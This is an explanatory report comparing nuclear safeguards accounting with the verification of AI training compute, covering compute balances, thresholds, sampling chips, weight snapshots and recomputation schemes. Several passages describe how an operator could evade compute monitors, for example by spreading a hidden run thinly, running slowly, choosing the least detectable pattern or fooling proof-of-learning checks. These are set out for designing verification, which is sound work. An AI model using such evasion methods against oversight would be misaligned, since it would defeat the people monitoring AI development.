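The detection limit grows with the number of chips, while the threshold stays the same. Large plutonium plants have the same problem. Cochran notes that spent fuel from power reactors is typically about 1% plutonium. A plant with Rokkasho's design capacity of 800 tonnes of fuel a year would therefore handle about 8,000 kg of plutonium a year, and 8 kg is 0.1% of that. Cochran estimated that a state with a plant of this size could divert 8 kg in about a month without detection.

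A million chips like those in the invented cluster would perform 1.3 × 10²⁸ FLOP in a year. A run of 10²⁵ FLOP is about 0.08% of that, so finding it from the balance alone would be roughly as hard as finding a bomb's worth of plutonium missing from Rokkasho's accounts. Finding the run would require a shared error of about 0.02% or less. A run of 10²⁶ FLOP would be ten times as large, but finding it would still require a shared error of about 0.2% or less. Dividing the chips into smaller balance areas would help if the hidden run stayed within one of them, but not if the operator spread it evenly over all of them, because it would then be the same small share of each.

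### When an honest operator fails the balance

Under-reporting is only half of the problem, because an honest operator may be unable to account for all of its chip-hours. Suppose the operator of the invented cluster keeps every chip busy, achieves 40% utilization and declares all 3.1 × 10²⁶ FLOP. The auditor, worried about hidden efficiency, assumes that a competent operator would achieve 60%. The declared work then accounts for

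216 million × 40 ÷ 60 = 144 million chip-hours

The other 72 million, a third of the total, are unexplained. At 60% utilization they could supply 1.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP, so the operator appears to have room for a hidden run well above the state laws' threshold.

Each percentage point by which the auditor overestimates utilization adds 7.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP to the apparent gap, so an overestimate of 1.3 points would make it look as if a run of 10²⁵ FLOP were missing. An honest operator whose utilization is overestimated this much would trigger a false alarm in every balance period, whereas false alarms in the nuclear test occur at random in 5% of periods.

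Baker and colleagues suggest using more realistic utilization estimates, giving slower operators technical help, and watching the pattern of power use or data traffic. An operator who found a way to work much faster than the auditor assumed might well change that pattern, so the auditor would not need to assume an extreme utilization to guard against every conceivable gain. Some operators have good reasons to work less efficiently, such as giving users faster answers, which the auditor could confirm by measuring response times from the user's end.

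If a gap remains, they recommend first asking for clarification, and they cite arms control studies that found standing commissions useful for resolving such questions. The auditor could then investigate the suspicious site more closely, for example by inspecting more of its chips or workloads. After that, people might examine declarations that normally only programs would process. In extreme cases, the auditor could demand that the operator turn off some or all of its chips during the investigation. Governments might also impose partial penalties, so that a cheat could not commit repeated ambiguous violations unpunished.

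Investigations take time and money, so the prospect of one would give operators a reason to keep good records. But a shutdown would be hard to justify over a gap that a slightly wrong utilization figure could explain. Until auditors can estimate utilization more closely, they could use the balance to decide where to investigate, but would need other evidence before imposing serious penalties.

### Falling compute requirements

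The compute threshold is also less stable than the nuclear one. The computation needed to reach a given AI capability falls steeply each year because developers keep improving their algorithms and data. Physics limits how little plutonium can make a bomb. A skilled designer may need only a third as much as an unskilled one, according to Cochran's table, but the amount does not fall steeply from year to year.

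In December 2025, *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, by Ho and colleagues, estimated that algorithmic efficiency was improving about sixfold a year. Scher and colleagues used an older estimate of threefold. The next table applies both rates to a capability that initially takes 10²⁶ FLOP.

| Years later | Threefold improvement a year | Sixfold improvement a year |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP | 1.7 × 10²⁵ FLOP |
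| 2 | 1.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP | 2.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP |
| 3 | 3.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP | 4.6 × 10²³ FLOP |

At the start, the auditor of the invented cluster would almost certainly detect a hidden run of this kind. With the same 5% shared error, a run producing an equally capable model would become too small to detect reliably after about seven months at the slower rate of progress, or four and a half at the faster one. Progress can also be sudden. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer design behind today's language models alone cut the computation needed by a factor of about seven.

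A fixed threshold can therefore miss capable models. Scher and colleagues give two examples that were near the frontier in 2025: DeepSeek-R1, trained with about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B, trained with about 5 × 10²⁴. Both figures are at most about half the EU's threshold and a twentieth of the state laws' threshold. Some other models have too little public data for a confident estimate, so outsiders may be unable to tell whether those models exceed a threshold.

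Scher and colleagues would respond by restricting research into better algorithms and by allowing quick changes to the limits. The head of the treaty's technical body could change a limit immediately if waiting would create a security risk. The change would last 30 days unless the treaty's council, initially the United States and China, approved it for longer. Scher and colleagues expect that consumer computers would eventually become dangerous without the research restrictions, and they doubt that anyone could or should monitor those computers.

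Baker and colleagues do not expect any fixed limit to last. They think verification should cover the most advanced models, so that people can understand new capabilities and prepare defences before those capabilities spread. They define large-scale work without naming current chips, because today's industrial computing power may be a consumer product in a few years.

A threshold meant to prevent a particular dangerous capability has to fall as algorithms improve. One meant to monitor the leading developers may instead have to rise as they use more computation and others catch up with their earlier models.

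*EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reported that France and Germany wanted the EU to raise its threshold to reduce the burden on local firms, and that the European Commission could change it without new legislation. In April 2026, *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported that tens of models were likely to pass 10²⁵ FLOP in the coming months, but that the Commission had not committed to updating the threshold.

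### Does AI have a threshold at all?

Some critics think the comparison with a significant quantity is mistaken. In *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (AI Frontiers, 2025), Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn argue that nuclear weapons have a binary strategic value, since even one old, crude bomb transforms a state's position, while AI is more like electricity or the combustion engine, whose usefulness depends on how well it performs. They also say that AI has no input like plutonium, which is indispensable and which a group of countries can control. Chips come closest, but smugglers have obtained them despite export controls, and better algorithms can partly replace them.

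The evidence mostly supports Horowitz and Kahn's claim that the value of AI is continuous. Baker and colleagues refuse to name an exact threshold for much the same reason, which is that a model trained with 1.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP is unlikely to be much more dangerous than a similar one trained with 0.9 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

A threshold can be useful even if danger does not rise suddenly at that point. *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025) explains that a developer whose model exceeds the EU's threshold can contest the presumption of systemic risk by showing that the model's capabilities pose no such risk. The European Commission can also designate other models as posing systemic risk. Regulators can use the threshold to choose which models to examine first.

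Governments can also revise the threshold. *State AI Safety Laws* (2026), by the accounting firm KPMG, notes that both state laws give an agency a role in updating definitions as technology changes, annually in California's case. Such revisions work better for legal duties than for measurement. If a legislature lowers a threshold sixfold, which it can do in a day, an auditor may need years to make meters six times more accurate.

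States have agreed on limits for other continuous quantities too. Scher and colleagues cite the 1974 Threshold Test Ban Treaty, in which the United States and the Soviet Union capped underground nuclear tests at 150 kilotons. A 151-kiloton test would have differed little from a 149-kiloton one, but the cap was still meant to hinder work on larger warheads. The significant quantity is partly a convention as well. The IAEA's definition of diversion has no minimum amount, so a state that removes 1 kg of plutonium for a weapon has diverted material even though the inspectors' goal is to detect 8 kg.

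Horowitz and Kahn allow that superintelligence, if built, might give its creator a lasting advantage and so have the all-or-nothing effect they attribute to nuclear weapons. An auditor would then have to prevent anyone from building it even once, but nobody could say in advance how much computation it would require.

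## How soon a diversion must be detected

A detection goal also sets a time limit. If inspectors discover that 8 kg of plutonium went missing a year ago, the state may already have built a bomb with it. The time limit for nuclear material depends on how long it takes to turn the material into bomb parts, while the limit for computation depends mainly on how long the training run takes.

### Conversion time and the traditional goals

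The IAEA defines conversion time as the time a state would need to turn a given form of nuclear material into the metal components of a nuclear explosive. To be cautious, the agency assumes the state already has every facility it needs, has practised the process on substitute materials, and has built and tested the rest of the device. It also leaves out the time needed to move the material and assemble the weapon.

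Detection time traditionally meant the longest time that could pass between a diversion and its detection, and the IAEA wanted it to roughly match the conversion time. This led to three "timeliness goals", which Cochran quotes from an earlier edition of the agency's glossary.

| Starting material | Conversion time | Traditional timeliness goal |
|---|---|---|
| Plutonium or highly enriched uranium as metal | 7–10 days | One month |
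| The same materials as pure compounds, unused mixed-oxide fuel or scrap | 1–3 weeks | One month |
| The same materials inside irradiated fuel | 1–3 months | Three months |
| Low-enriched uranium or thorium | 3–12 months | One year |

The goals determined how often inspectors should check for a sudden loss. Cochran accepts the estimate for metal, partly because, by his reckoning, Los Alamos made the last uranium components of the Hiroshima bomb in nine days or less in July 1945. But he is puzzled that the goal for such material is a month, by which time the components could have been ready for weeks.

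He also argues that a month is too short for diplomacy. The agency's staff would have to report to its Board of Governors, and the Board to the UN Security Council, before any government began to apply pressure. He adds that limited resources and resistance from member states kept inspections less frequent than the goals required.

Conversion time also depends heavily on what a state has prepared in secret. Cochran cites an Oak Ridge National Laboratory study of a small, crude reprocessing plant. The plant would take four to six months to build but would produce its first 10 kg of plutonium about a week after it started running. A state that built the plant before diverting any spent fuel would leave inspectors much less time.

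### How state-level approaches changed the goals

Between 1988 and 1995, the IAEA wrote Safeguards Criteria that specified how often and how thoroughly to inspect each type of facility. In these criteria, the IAEA cautiously assumed that any state might have the means to convert diverted material.

Since the early 2000s, the agency has written separate plans, called state-level approaches, for individual states. For a state under the standard agreement, analysts first identify the technically plausible paths to one significant quantity of weapon-usable metal, without judging whether the state intends to follow any of them. One path is to divert spent fuel, reprocess it secretly at a declared plant, and turn the plutonium into metal at an undeclared site.

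Detection time now means the time available to detect a step on such a path, for example from the diversion to the end of the path. The IAEA can set a target, such as a required probability of detecting the diversion of one significant quantity within a set period. The three traditional goals are therefore no longer a uniform timetable. Even the earlier glossary allowed longer goals in states where the IAEA had found no sign of undeclared material or activities. The Safeguards Criteria remain the main basis for inspections in states that have no state-level approach.

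### Abrupt and protracted diversion

In what the IAEA calls an abrupt diversion, an operator removes a significant quantity of material, or a smaller amount that is still a large fraction of the stock, in a single action. In a protracted diversion, the operator makes many small removals that add up to a significant quantity over a balance period.

Inspectors can discover an abrupt diversion by checking the stock between the main inventories, since a large part of it will be gone. A protracted diversion may leave every container looking nearly full, so inspectors rely on the material balance for the whole period. Under the Safeguards Criteria, the timeliness goal applied only to abrupt diversion. The agency had to be able to conclude that nobody had abruptly removed a significant quantity during the year, while the material balance covered slower losses.

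### Near-real-time accountancy

A large reprocessing plant may stop for a full clean-out and inventory only once a year. Near-real-time accountancy is meant to close balances far more often while the plant keeps running. According to the *Near Real Time Material Accountancy Technical Status Report* (1983), it combines frequent measurements of the material inside the process with statistical tests on the resulting series of balances.

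Most of the material in process is in buffer tanks, where operators can measure it. But the report found that operators apparently could not directly measure the plutonium in the solvent extraction system, where chemicals separate it from uranium and waste. Changes in the amount of this unmeasured plutonium could be mistaken for losses or conceal real ones.

The statistical tests are called sequential because inspectors repeat them as each new balance arrives. The simplest adds up every MUF so far and raises an alarm if the total is too large. Shoman (2024), in *MAPIT User's Guide*, explains that this test detects slow losses well when they begin early in the series and less well when they begin late.

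A popular alternative is Page's test. Inspectors first adjust the MUF values for the errors that neighbouring balances share, and express each one in standard deviations. They then update a running score:

new score = previous score + latest adjusted MUF − k, or zero if that is negative

Here k is a small allowance for ordinary error. Suppose five monthly balances give adjusted values of 0.3, −0.8, 1.6, 1.2 and 1.9. With k = 0.5, the scores are 0, 0, 1.1, 1.8 and 3.2. If inspectors set the alarm at 3, it goes off in the fifth month, although no single month's value reached two standard deviations from zero. Resetting negative scores to zero prevents an apparent gain in the early months from hiding a later loss.

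Shoman notes that inspectors may run two versions of the test side by side, one with a small k to detect slow losses and one with a large k to detect sudden losses.

### Why smaller balances don't catch slow losses

In 1981, the statisticians Avenhaus and Jaech showed that splitting a balance period into shorter ones does not raise the chance of detecting a slow loss by the end of the full period. As Sandia National Laboratories summarises it, this result holds when the pattern of the loss is unknown and the overall false-alarm rate is fixed. Less material passes through in each shorter period, so σMUF, the expected measurement error, is smaller. But the most powerful test is to add the shorter balances back together, which gives the same result as never having split them.

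Two half-periods show why. The closing stock of the first half is the opening stock of the second, so it cancels when an inspector adds the two balances:

(opening stock + first receipts − first removals − midpoint stock) + (midpoint stock + second receipts − second removals − closing stock) = MUF for the whole period

The midpoint measurement therefore adds nothing to the total. It could help only if inspectors tested each half separately, but two tests give two chances of a false alarm. To keep the overall false-alarm rate at 5%, they would have to use a stricter threshold for each half.

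In this example, 24 kg goes missing from the invented plutonium plant, which has a σMUF of 10.5 kg over one year. The table assumes that errors in different parts of the year are independent and ignores the small errors in the intermediate stocks. The overall false-alarm rate is 5% in every case.

| How the 24 kg goes missing | One yearly balance | Two half-year tests | Twelve monthly tests |
|---|---|---|---|
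| Evenly over the year | 74% | 60% | 26% |
| All at once | 74% | 90% | Over 99.9% |

The monthly tests are much worse at catching the slow theft, because only 2 kg goes missing each month and the monthly error is about 3 kg, but much better at catching the sudden theft, because all 24 kg goes missing in one month. Inspectors could choose the test to suit the pattern if they knew which one to expect, but an operator who knows the test can choose the pattern it is least likely to detect.

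Avenhaus and Jaech considered only random errors. Burr and Hamada later showed that including systematic error does not remove the limitation. In the example, if one constant bias caused all the error, both halves would be wrong by the same percentage. Testing them separately would catch the even loss 74% of the time, as often as a single yearly test.

The result also applies to space. Splitting a plant into two balance areas requires measuring the material that passes between them, and that measurement cancels out when an inspector combines the areas.

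Frequent balances are still useful for catching abrupt losses and for locating a loss. An inspector who finds a shortfall in one area in March has much less to search than one who finds the same shortfall in a whole plant over a year. Frequent balances can also give earlier warning of a loss that is large compared with the monthly error, such as the leak at Thorp. Burr and Hamada's *Revisiting Statistical Aspects of Nuclear Material Accounting* (2013) considers closing such balances with the data that operators already collect to monitor their processes.

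### A training run as the deadline

The hypothetical cluster would need about 29 days to complete a run of 10²⁶ FLOP using all its chips, or about 145 days using a fifth of them.

The finished model has almost no conversion time. Developers usually refine a model further before using it, but this generally takes much less computation than the main run. A model with 405 billion parameters, the size of the largest Llama 3.1 model, takes up about 810 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter, so an operator could send it elsewhere in about 11 minutes over a 10-gigabit-per-second link. Shutting down the cluster after that achieves little, so to be useful, detection must come before the run ends.

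Using the model at scale takes many chips, which would give an auditor another chance to notice it. But Baker and colleagues caution that a frontier model may not have to be deployed at scale to be dangerous.

With a 90-day balance period, an operator who starts the 29-day run on the first day has the finished model 61 days before the period closes. The auditor would almost certainly find the missing computation when the balance closed, but too late to stop the run. The 145-day run would be 62% complete at that point, so the auditor would still have 55 days to stop it.

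Weekly balances would solve much of this problem for large, fast runs. The next table gives the chance of an alarm from any balance that falls entirely within the run. As before, it assumes that the auditor knows the declared work exactly and that the estimate of the cluster's output has a 5% error shared by all the chips.

| Share of the cluster used | Time to reach 10²⁶ FLOP | Chance of an alarm |
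|---|---|---|
| 100% | 29 days | Over 99.9% |
| 20% | 145 days | 99% |
| 10% | 289 days | 64% |
| 5% | 579 days | 26% |

As with slow thefts of plutonium, the error from a constant bias grows as fast as the hidden run, so these chances are the same whether the balance covers one week or three months. Testing every week would not make the slowest runs easier to find, and would produce few additional false alarms. But an honest operator whose meters were badly biased would fail the test every week until somebody recalibrated them.

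An operator therefore has to choose between finishing quickly and staying hidden. A run on 5% of the cluster would probably not show up in the balance, but it would take 19 months, leaving much more time for a whistleblower or another kind of check to expose it. Better algorithms might also make the model outdated before it was finished.

The deadline also depends on the size of the cluster. A cluster of 10,000 similar chips would need 289 days to perform 10²⁶ FLOP even if it did nothing else, whereas one with a million chips would need 2.9 days. An auditor could use these times the way the IAEA uses acquisition paths, checking the largest clusters every day or two and the smaller ones every few months. For operators with several clusters, the calculation would have to count all their chips together.

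### Is an unfinished run worthless?

An auditor has to detect a diversion before the training run ends, because half a run, unlike half the plutonium for a bomb, can already be useful. Developers regularly save intermediate copies of the model, called checkpoints, so that they don't lose the whole run if hardware fails, and each checkpoint is a working model.

If the auditor stopped the 29-day run on day 20, the operator would keep a checkpoint trained with about 6.9 × 10²⁵ FLOP. That is nearly seven times the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP, which the run would have passed within three days. The checkpoint might perform somewhat worse than a model whose developers had planned to stop there, because developers often adjust the training settings towards the end of a run. But the operator could make those adjustments later, or resume the run on other chips.

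Early detection still helps. Stopping the run on day 5 would leave the operator with 1.7 × 10²⁵ FLOP, about a sixth of the planned total. Each day of delay on the whole cluster gives away another 3.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, so the auditor faces a steadily rising cost instead of a single deadline:

hidden computation = hidden FLOP per day × days until someone stops the run

An operator could also make many small runs. A run of 10²⁴ FLOP would take the whole cluster about seven hours, and a hundred of them would use as much computation as the 29-day run. If each run trained a separate model from scratch, none of the models would be equivalent to one trained with 10²⁶ FLOP. But the runs could help the operator find a better training method, which would reduce the computation needed for a later large run.

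If each run instead continued from the previous run's checkpoint, the hundred runs would amount to one long run with pauses. The auditor could stop it at any point, but the operator would keep the progress saved at the last checkpoint. This is close to a protracted diversion, and detecting it requires a cumulative total for the cluster as well as frequent balances. The total would show how much computation was missing, but not whether it had gone into one model or a hundred.

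### What happens after an alarm

The people who respond to an alarm also need time. Baker and colleagues propose increasingly costly and intrusive steps, from a request for clarification through a focused investigation to a precautionary pause. They compare the focused investigation with the IAEA's practice of having a plant's inventory remeasured, which the agency describes as slow and costly.

If that fails, automated tests that normally report only whether the operator has complied could report more detail. Employees who already work on the project would be the first people allowed to read the declarations. The auditor's own staff would be the last, and they could inspect the code directly, though this would expose the operator's secrets.

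The table shows a hidden run going through a simplified version of this sequence. The durations are invented, and the run starts just after a weekly balance has closed.

| Step completed | Day of the run | Hidden FLOP, whole cluster | Hidden FLOP, a fifth of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Next weekly balance raises an alarm | 7 | 2.4 × 10²⁵ | 4.8 × 10²⁴ |
| Operator answers questions | 12 | 4.1 × 10²⁵ | 8.3 × 10²⁴ |
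| Auditor finishes a focused investigation | 22 | 7.6 × 10²⁵ | 1.5 × 10²⁵ |
| Governments agree to a pause | 29 | 10²⁶ | 2.0 × 10²⁵ |

On the whole cluster, the pause would come just as the run finished, even though every step was fairly quick by diplomatic standards. Switching to daily balances would save six days at most. Baker and colleagues estimate that the cost of most kinds of check rises roughly in proportion to their timeliness, so daily checks would cost about seven times as much as weekly ones. They also point out that faster checks eventually stop being worth the money. If clarification and political deliberation take days, learning of a problem a few hours sooner makes little difference.

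The auditor could save some time by doing several checks at once, for example by looking for undeclared clusters while testing the declared work. Pausing the chips before the investigation is finished would save more. Governments could agree in advance that a large enough gap triggers a short pause, or at least a pause of the chips whose work nobody can explain. The operator would then gain nothing by answering questions slowly.

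An automatic pause would make false alarms expensive. Switching off the whole hypothetical cluster for ten days would lose 24 million chip-hours, worth $48 million at $2 per chip-hour, a price Baker and colleagues use in another calculation. With a 5% false-alarm rate, about one honest cluster in 20 would face such a pause. The threshold for an automatic pause should therefore be much stricter than the one for asking questions. At a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, a balance would still almost always detect a run using the whole cluster, and would detect one using a fifth of it about 82% of the time.

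A pause would also stop only the clusters the auditor knows about, and the operator might already have moved a checkpoint to another cluster. Baker and colleagues mention one hypothetical way around the problem of speed, which is to build chips or server enclosures with tamper-proof locks that prevent forbidden runs.

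## Checking declarations by sampling and repeating the work

The operator supplies every figure in a material balance, so an operator who takes plutonium but records the containers as full can still report a MUF of zero. Inspectors have to measure some of the containers themselves to find the loss. A compute balance has the same weakness, because declared work counts against the available chip-hours whether or not the chips did it.

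### How many containers to check

Inspectors have the right to measure declared material independently and to test the operator's instruments. Measuring every item at a large store would take too long, so inspectors measure a random sample from the operator's list. The IAEA calls a discrepancy a defect if it is too large to be measurement error, and distinguishes three sizes. In a gross defect, all or most of an item's declared material is missing. In a partial defect, a fraction of the material is still there. In a bias defect, only a small fraction is missing.

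Suppose a store holds 1,000 containers, each with 0.8 kg of plutonium. An operator who wants 8 kg and empties whole containers has to empty 10 and falsify their records. If an inspector checks n of the N containers, any one of them escapes the sample with probability 1 − n/N, and all r falsified ones escape with a probability of roughly (1 − n/N)ʳ. Setting this equal to β, the chance of a miss that the inspector is prepared to accept, gives

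n ≈ N × (1 − β^(1/r))

For a 95% chance of picking at least one empty container, β is 0.05 and

n ≈ 1,000 × (1 − 0.05^(1/10)) = 259

The IAEA commonly aims for a detection probability of 20%, 50% or 90%, depending on the case. Here those levels would require 23, 67 and 206 checks.

An operator could also take a little material from each of many containers. The inspector would then need fewer checks, but each would have to be more precise.

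| How 8 kg goes missing | Type of defect | Checks for a 95% chance of picking an affected container | What each check must notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| All of the material in 10 containers | Gross | 259 | An empty container |
| 10% of the material in 100 containers | Partial | 30 | 80 g missing from 800 g |
| 1% of the material in all 1,000 | Bias | 1 | 8 g missing from 800 g |

Picking a defective container helps only if the measurement detects the defect. Suppose an inspector's instrument has a standard error of 3%, and the inspector treats any shortfall above 9% as a defect. A container with 10% missing would fail that test only about 63% of the time, so the inspector would need 47 checks instead of 30. The IAEA divides a sample among several methods, using quick tests to look for gross defects and making as few precise measurements as it can.

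### The operator–inspector difference

No single measurement with a 1% error can reliably show that 1% is missing. Inspectors look for bias defects by averaging the differences between the operator's values and their own, then scaling the average up to the whole store. The result is the D statistic:

D = number of containers × average of (operator's value − inspector's value)

If 30 containers hold on average 8 g less than the amounts on their labels, D for the store is 8 kg. A random error of 1% on each measurement would give D a standard error of about 1.5 kg, so 8 kg would be hard to explain by chance. But an inspector's instrument that read 1% low every time would be enough to produce a D of 8 kg. As with MUF, taking more measurements doesn't remove a systematic error.

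Inspectors use D together with MUF because an operator can divide a loss between them. Suppose the operator of the invented plutonium plant takes 20 kg in a year when the measurement errors happen to cancel out. It overstates the closing stock by 12 kg, and the other 8 kg shows up as MUF, well below the alarm threshold of 17.3 kg. Inspectors can correct the operator's balance with their own measurements:

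inspector's estimate of MUF = MUF − D

For a whole balance area, each difference in D has the same sign as its quantity in the balance. Closing stock is subtracted, so overstating it by 12 kg makes D −12 kg, and the inspector's estimate is 8 + 12 = 20 kg. D alone would probably expose the false labels, but the combined figure also gives the full loss.

All of this assumes the operator cannot predict which items the inspectors will choose. The IAEA carries out random inspections at short notice at fuel fabrication plants. The operator files its figures in a "mailbox" almost in real time, before it knows whether an inspection is coming, so it cannot tailor them to the inspectors' choice.

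### Sampling chips

A compute auditor could sample chips in much the same way. Suppose a tenth of the invented cluster's 100,000 chips are working on an undeclared run. Each random check has a 90% chance of landing on a chip outside that run, so the chance that 29 checks all miss it is 0.9²⁹, or just under 5%. The auditor then has a 95% chance of finding at least one chip working on the run, provided each check reveals what the chip is doing at that moment. This chance would be practically the same for a cluster of a million chips, because it depends on the share of chips involved, not their number.

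The auditor has to choose times at random as well as chips. An operator could use every chip for hidden work on nine days out of 90, instead of a tenth of the chips on all 90 days, and 29 checks on a single day would probably miss that. The next table assumes that the auditor spreads the checks randomly over all the chips and all 90 days, and that hidden work runs at 40% utilization.

| Hidden work | Share of the cluster's chip-hours | Random checks for 95% detection |
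|---|---|---|
| 10²⁶ FLOP | 32% | 8 |
| 1.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP (the 11 million unexplained chip-hours) | 5.1% | 58 |
| 10²⁵ FLOP | 3.2% | 92 |
| 10²⁴ FLOP | 0.32% | 931 |

These numbers are encouraging compared with the compute balance, which could reliably detect a run of 10²⁵ FLOP only if the shared measurement error was about 1%. Sampling can also detect a run quickly. If a hidden run used a fifth of the chips, one random check a day would have a 95% chance of finding it within 14 days. A run of 10²⁶ FLOP would be about a tenth complete by then.

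The difficulty is finding a check that reliably reveals what a chip is doing. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* tested a sensor clamped to the power lead of one Nvidia H200 chip. With sound reference recordings of declared work, the method detected all 188 episodes of training hidden between stretches of declared inference, with a median delay of three seconds. It raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work. At that rate, sensors on all the chips in the invented cluster would raise about 11,000 false alarms an hour, so the auditor would need a second test before investigating any of them. The experiment also used a small model on a single chip, conditions very different from those of a large training run spread over thousands of chips.

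An auditor can test such a monitor on known training workloads, much as an inspector tests an instrument on material of known content. In the experiment, a working monitor flagged all of the known training, while one with a badly set threshold flagged only 0.17% of it. But the test did not expose a threshold raised by contaminated reference data, because the monitor still flagged ordinary training and missed only hidden training.

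### Shavit's weight snapshots

Checking what a chip is doing now does not show what it did last week. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) proposed making chips keep a partial record of their past activity. During training, each chip holds some of the model's weights (its adjustable numbers) in memory. At random moments, perhaps once every ten days on average, the chip's built-in software would copy those weights to the operator's storage. It would also save a hash of the copy where the operator could not alter it.

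Inspectors would later pick chips at random and examine them at the data centre or a neutral site. They would confirm the serial number, read the stored hashes and look for signs of tampering. The operator would then have to explain each hash by supplying the matching weights and a "training transcript", which contains the data in order, the training settings and a series of checkpoints.

The number of chips to inspect follows from the chance q that a randomly chosen chip holds evidence of the run:

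q = (share of chips the run needs) × (chance that a chip in the run saved at least one snapshot)

chips to inspect = ln(1 − p) ÷ ln(1 − q)

Here p is the required probability of detection and ln is the natural logarithm. At peak speed, a 30-day run of 10²⁵ FLOP would need about 3.9% of the invented cluster's chips. With one snapshot every ten days, a chip used for all 30 days has a 95% chance of saving at least one. That makes q about 3.7%, so inspectors would have to examine 62 chips a month for a 90% chance of finding the run. Shavit assumes peak speed as a precaution, because a faster run can use fewer chips. At 40% utilization, the run would need more chips, and inspectors would have to examine only 24.

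A snapshot from the first 10²⁵ FLOP of a run can't show that the run exceeded the limit, since the operator might have stopped there. Shavit therefore promises detection only for runs of at least twice the limit, and suggests halving the detection threshold if that is too lax.

The required sample grows with the number of chips. Shavit estimated that detecting a training run of about 10²⁵ FLOP anywhere among ten million faster chips would take 232,000 inspections a year. If each inspector checked 1,000 chips a year, this would require about 232 inspectors, compared with the 280 that the IAEA had in 2021.

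### Checking a training transcript

Inspectors would also have to establish that a transcript is genuine. Repeating the whole run would take as much computation as the original, and Shavit expected small hardware differences to make even two identical runs diverge. Shavit borrowed a method called proof of learning, in which the inspector chooses a few pairs of neighbouring checkpoints, repeats only the training between them, and accepts the transcript if the results are close enough.

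The repeated training would take place on a "trusted cluster", a set of chips with no outside connections that both sides trust. The inspector would learn whether the transcript passed but would not see the data or the model. Operators could also record hashes of their settings and training data before a run starts, much like the nuclear mailbox. Shavit did not claim to have a secure test. Researchers had already fooled earlier versions of proof of learning, and a state might be willing to spend more on a false transcript than the original run cost.

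The scheme also relied on security features built into the chips, which many chips already sold lacked. Later proposals moved much of the recording outside the chip. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) describes a scheme that combines simple verification hardware installed in data centres with a separate data centre, verified by both sides, that can repeat computations privately. It concludes that verifying compliance with rules on AI in data centres appears possible within a few years, given a serious effort.

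### Cankaya's proposal to recompute random outputs

A more detailed plan comes from Cankaya (2026), in *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a working paper from MIRI that openly asks readers to find its mistakes. It is for rival states that do not trust each other's chips, and it is meant to work with AI hardware already in use. The system would work as follows:

1. Devices on the network cables copy the traffic entering and leaving a group of servers. They send hashes of it to the verifier, while the operator keeps the original data.
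2. The operator writes a manifest stating which computation produced each stretch of traffic.
3. Later, the verifier picks some of the hashes at random, and the operator feeds the original data into an isolated checking facility inside the data centre.
4. Computers in the facility confirm that the data matches the hashes, repeat the computation and compare the result with the recorded output.
5. At least three sets of computers do this separately, one trusted by the operator, one by the verifier and one by a third party. No result leaves the facility unless they agree.

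The machine that repeats the computation is not given the operator's claimed output, so it cannot copy it. The same precaution makes sense in nuclear inspection, where the figure on a container's label can influence the person measuring the container.

If the operator cannot produce the original data, or the data does not match its hash, the operator fails the check. If repeating the work produces output that does not match the original, the cause may be a false declaration or a technical fault. Cankaya wants the parties to test the system for typical false alarms before using it, and to agree in advance on how an investigation would proceed.

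A clean set of results puts an upper limit on how much of the record is false. If a share p of the records is false, the chance that n random checks all pass is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives

p ≈ 3 ÷ n

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. If n checks find no failures, the verifier can therefore say with 95% confidence that the false share is below about 3/n. The last column of the table converts that share into computation on the invented cluster over 90 days, as if the operator had declared everything the cluster did.

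| Checks, all passed | Upper limit on the false share | Equivalent computation |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2.95% | 9.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP |
| 300 | 0.99% | 3.1 × 10²⁴ FLOP |
| 1,000 | 0.30% | 9.3 × 10²³ FLOP |
| 10,000 | 0.03% | 9.3 × 10²² FLOP |

The conversion works only if the verifier's chance of checking a record is proportional to the computation that record covers. If every record has an equal chance of selection, the verifier is no more likely to check a false record covering a week of training than one covering a single chat reply.

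Cankaya's alternative to the checking facility is a zero-knowledge proof, a mathematical proof of a computation's output that doesn't reveal the private inputs. Such proofs are still slow to produce. One existing system takes about 13 minutes on an Nvidia A100 to prove a single pass through a language model with 13 billion parameters. But 100 such chips could produce about 10,800 proofs a day, and if none failed, that would limit the false share to about 0.03%. Cankaya estimates that each proof would take ten times as long for a model 100 times as large.

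### How exactly AI work can be repeated

AI chips round the result of each addition, so the order of the additions can change the total. A chip that kept only three significant digits would round 1,004 to 1,000, so adding 4 to 1,000 twice would still give 1,000. If it added the two 4s first, it would get 1,008, which rounds to 1,010. Real chips keep more digits, but they add up millions of numbers in parallel, in an order that depends on the hardware, the software and how many requests they process together.

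*Signed but Steerable* (2026) measured such differences in software that turns text into lists of numbers, each at most about one in size. Repeated runs gave identical results, but changing the number of texts in a batch altered individual numbers by up to about 0.0000001 at 32-bit precision, and by about 0.0001 at 16-bit precision on a GPU. One 8-bit method shifted them by as much as 0.03, depending on which other texts were in the batch. *Exact Embedding Verification on an Edge NPU* (2026) found that the outputs of a small AI chip designed for use outside data centres were identical to the last bit whatever the batch size.

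For the large language models that a treaty would cover, the best evidence that outputs can be reproduced exactly comes from *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (Cankaya, 2026). Using ordinary inference software on Nvidia chips, Cankaya got identical outputs whenever the chip model, software versions, model weights, batch size and division of work between chips were the same. Two A100 cards rented from different companies also produced identical outputs. The exception was a few programs for compressed models, which added numbers in whatever order they arrived. Operators can avoid those programs. Of the conditions that matter, only batch size changes from moment to moment, and recording it takes one number per step.

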